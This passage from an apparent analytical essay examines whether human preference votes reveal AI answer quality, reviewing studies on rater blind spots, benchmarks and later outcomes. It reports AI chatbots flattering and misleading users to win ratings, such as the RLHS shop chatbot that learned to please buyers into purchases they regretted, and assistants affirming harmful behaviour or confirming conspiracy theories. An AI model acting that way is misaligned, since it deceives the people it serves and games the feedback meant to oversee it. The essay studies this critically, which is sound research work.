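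Two annotators with clinical training marked whether 60 of these responses endorsed the writer's account. Ninety-four US members of Prolific also rated the responses, with about three people rating each one. Most of a response's raters recognized the endorsement in only 18 of the 30 cases that both annotators had marked. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from 42% to 75%. The Prolific members found the three versions about equally helpful, giving average ratings of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

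Chi and colleagues conclude that preference has a blind spot. The missed endorsements support this more strongly than the equal helpfulness scores do. Across the full set of responses, the friend and the therapist differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations on endorsement, so even a rater who noticed every endorsement might have rated them equally helpful. Endorsement can also be right, as when someone really has been treated badly. The two annotators often disagreed about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40.

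Crowdworkers also tend to give higher ratings than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), their average ratings were higher on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and the median weighted kappa between the two groups was 0.33. If crowdworkers were equally generous to every response, comparisons between responses would not be affected, but the low kappa suggests that the two groups also differed about which responses were good.

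*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, where mistakes can be dangerous. Participants did not rate the responses that experts had called perfect as significantly easier or harder to act on than the rest. But experts called only 22 responses perfect, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

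Experts sometimes agree with the public. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and therapists rated AI answers above answers written by therapists. The AI answers may have been better, or therapists may like clear and encouraging prose as much as everyone else does. An expert's overall impression of a response is still a preference, so expert judgement tests correctness better when the experts look for specific errors.

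Benchmarks avoid relying on impressions by using questions with known answers. Petrova and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clear winner among HUMAINE's raters, ranked only 13th on HELM, a collection of such benchmarks. They take this as evidence of a dramatic gap between technical accuracy and human preference. One model's rank is weak evidence for that, especially since the two leaderboards cover different models and HUMAINE's raters mostly wanted everyday information. The correlation between the two rankings, across all the models on both lists, would be much more informative.

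Prolific reports a broader pattern, which it calls the reasoning paradox. In its data, reasoning models got top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but ranked in the bottom half. Raters seem to have found them careful but clinical, which fits the high odds ratio for engagement. A language model gave those marks, though, so the paradox is a disagreement between an AI judge and the public, and it doesn't establish that the less popular answers were more correct. Google's Gemini Pro models are prominent exceptions, since they reason before they answer and lead the ranking.

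High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model helps people either. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study in which models that did well on standard tests did poorly with real users. People often didn't know what information to give the model, and struggled to separate good information from bad in its answers. Benchmarks leave out both problems. A model that scores well on benchmarks may still give a poor answer to a rater who provides too little information, and the rater's vote can reflect that if the rater can tell the answer is poor.

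### After the conversation

*RLHS* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that people's opinions change once they learn the outcome. In a simulated shop, 200 people recruited through Prolific asked a chatbot about products they needed, such as a television with 8K resolution, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot, then learned whether the product they had bought met their needs, and rated it again. One version of the chatbot had been trained on feedback given straight after a conversation, and the other on feedback that took a simulated outcome into account.

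| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

If people had voted straight after the conversation, the two chatbots would have tied. The first had learned to please customers, and its ratings before the outcome had no significant correlation with how well the purchase served them. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3 8B, and a task that made deception easy, because only the chatbot could reveal the product's features. Most HUMAINE conversations give models less opportunity to mislead, and few have an outcome as clear as buying a television with the wrong screen.

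Personal advice is closer to ordinary use. Stanford (2026) reports an experiment, published in *Science*, on advice about interpersonal dilemmas. After talking to an agreeable AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they still preferred it, so a vote would have favoured its responses. Whether this harmed them depends on whether they had been in the wrong, but the models often affirmed people who described harmful or illegal behaviour.

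*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for similar effects in more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Some risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing a breakup message for the user to send word for word. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its moral verdict, but above average when the user had come to believe something false.

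The low ratings partly reflect selection, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by the regret users expressed, and someone who has just complained is unlikely to click thumbs up. The favourable ratings of false beliefs are more informative, and fit the simple explanation that people can't mark down a mistake they haven't discovered.

Researchers can also follow people up, as Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK took part in a randomised trial in which people discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They were asked about their well-being straight afterwards and again two weeks later (Popular Science, *Stop asking AI for life advice*). About 75% said they had followed the advice, and 60% did so even when it concerned severe problems or high stakes. The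 advice did not improve their well-being. However, general well-being is a demanding test, since good advice about a savings account wouldn't be expected to make someone measurably happier within two weeks.

Studies that measure a narrower outcome can find a benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points among people who used it and 7.26 points in a control group. The difference is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only 173 people answered the one-month questionnaire. But the result is evidence of a later benefit, which an immediate vote cannot provide.

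Participants in the two trials didn't choose between responses, so the results don't show whether the preferred response would have been more useful. HUMAINE could test this by randomly assigning raters who want advice to keep the transcript from either the model they preferred or the other one, then asking them two weeks later what they did and how it turned out. Its current question about how likely raters are to use a model again doesn't test this, because they answer it before acting on any advice.

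### Whether more rounds expose mistakes

Multi-turn studies give raters more chances to notice a model's mistakes. A rater who reads in B's second-round response that they can withdraw the money at any time, and in its fifth that there is a penalty, can see the contradiction without outside knowledge. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that having raters choose at every round was the best way to detect the chatbot that often made no sense.

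Further questions help less when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. In *RLHS*, shoppers had a second round to ask about anything they had skipped, but most customers of the first chatbot still regretted their purchase. A rater who asks B to confirm the ISA limit may get the same wrong figure, stated more confidently.

Longer conversations can even make false beliefs stronger. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations with a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality and found that the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Users built on each confirmation and rarely tested it. The researchers selected these conversations because they went badly, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary use. It does show that many rounds don't protect someone who wants to be told they are right.

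Models may also become slightly more agreeable as they learn about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages containing doubtful claims, with and without a long earlier conversation with the same user. The average rate of inappropriate agreement rose from about 22% to 23% with the earlier conversation, though some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed less. HUMAINE's six-round conversations are much shorter than the ones in that test.

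None of these studies varied the number of rounds while holding everything else constant. Researchers could do so by planting a known mistake in one model's first response and randomly assigning raters to vote after one, three or six rounds. If more rounds help raters spot mistakes, the model with the mistake should lose more often in the longer conversations. The result might well depend on the mistake, since raters may catch an arithmetic error but miss an outdated ISA limit.
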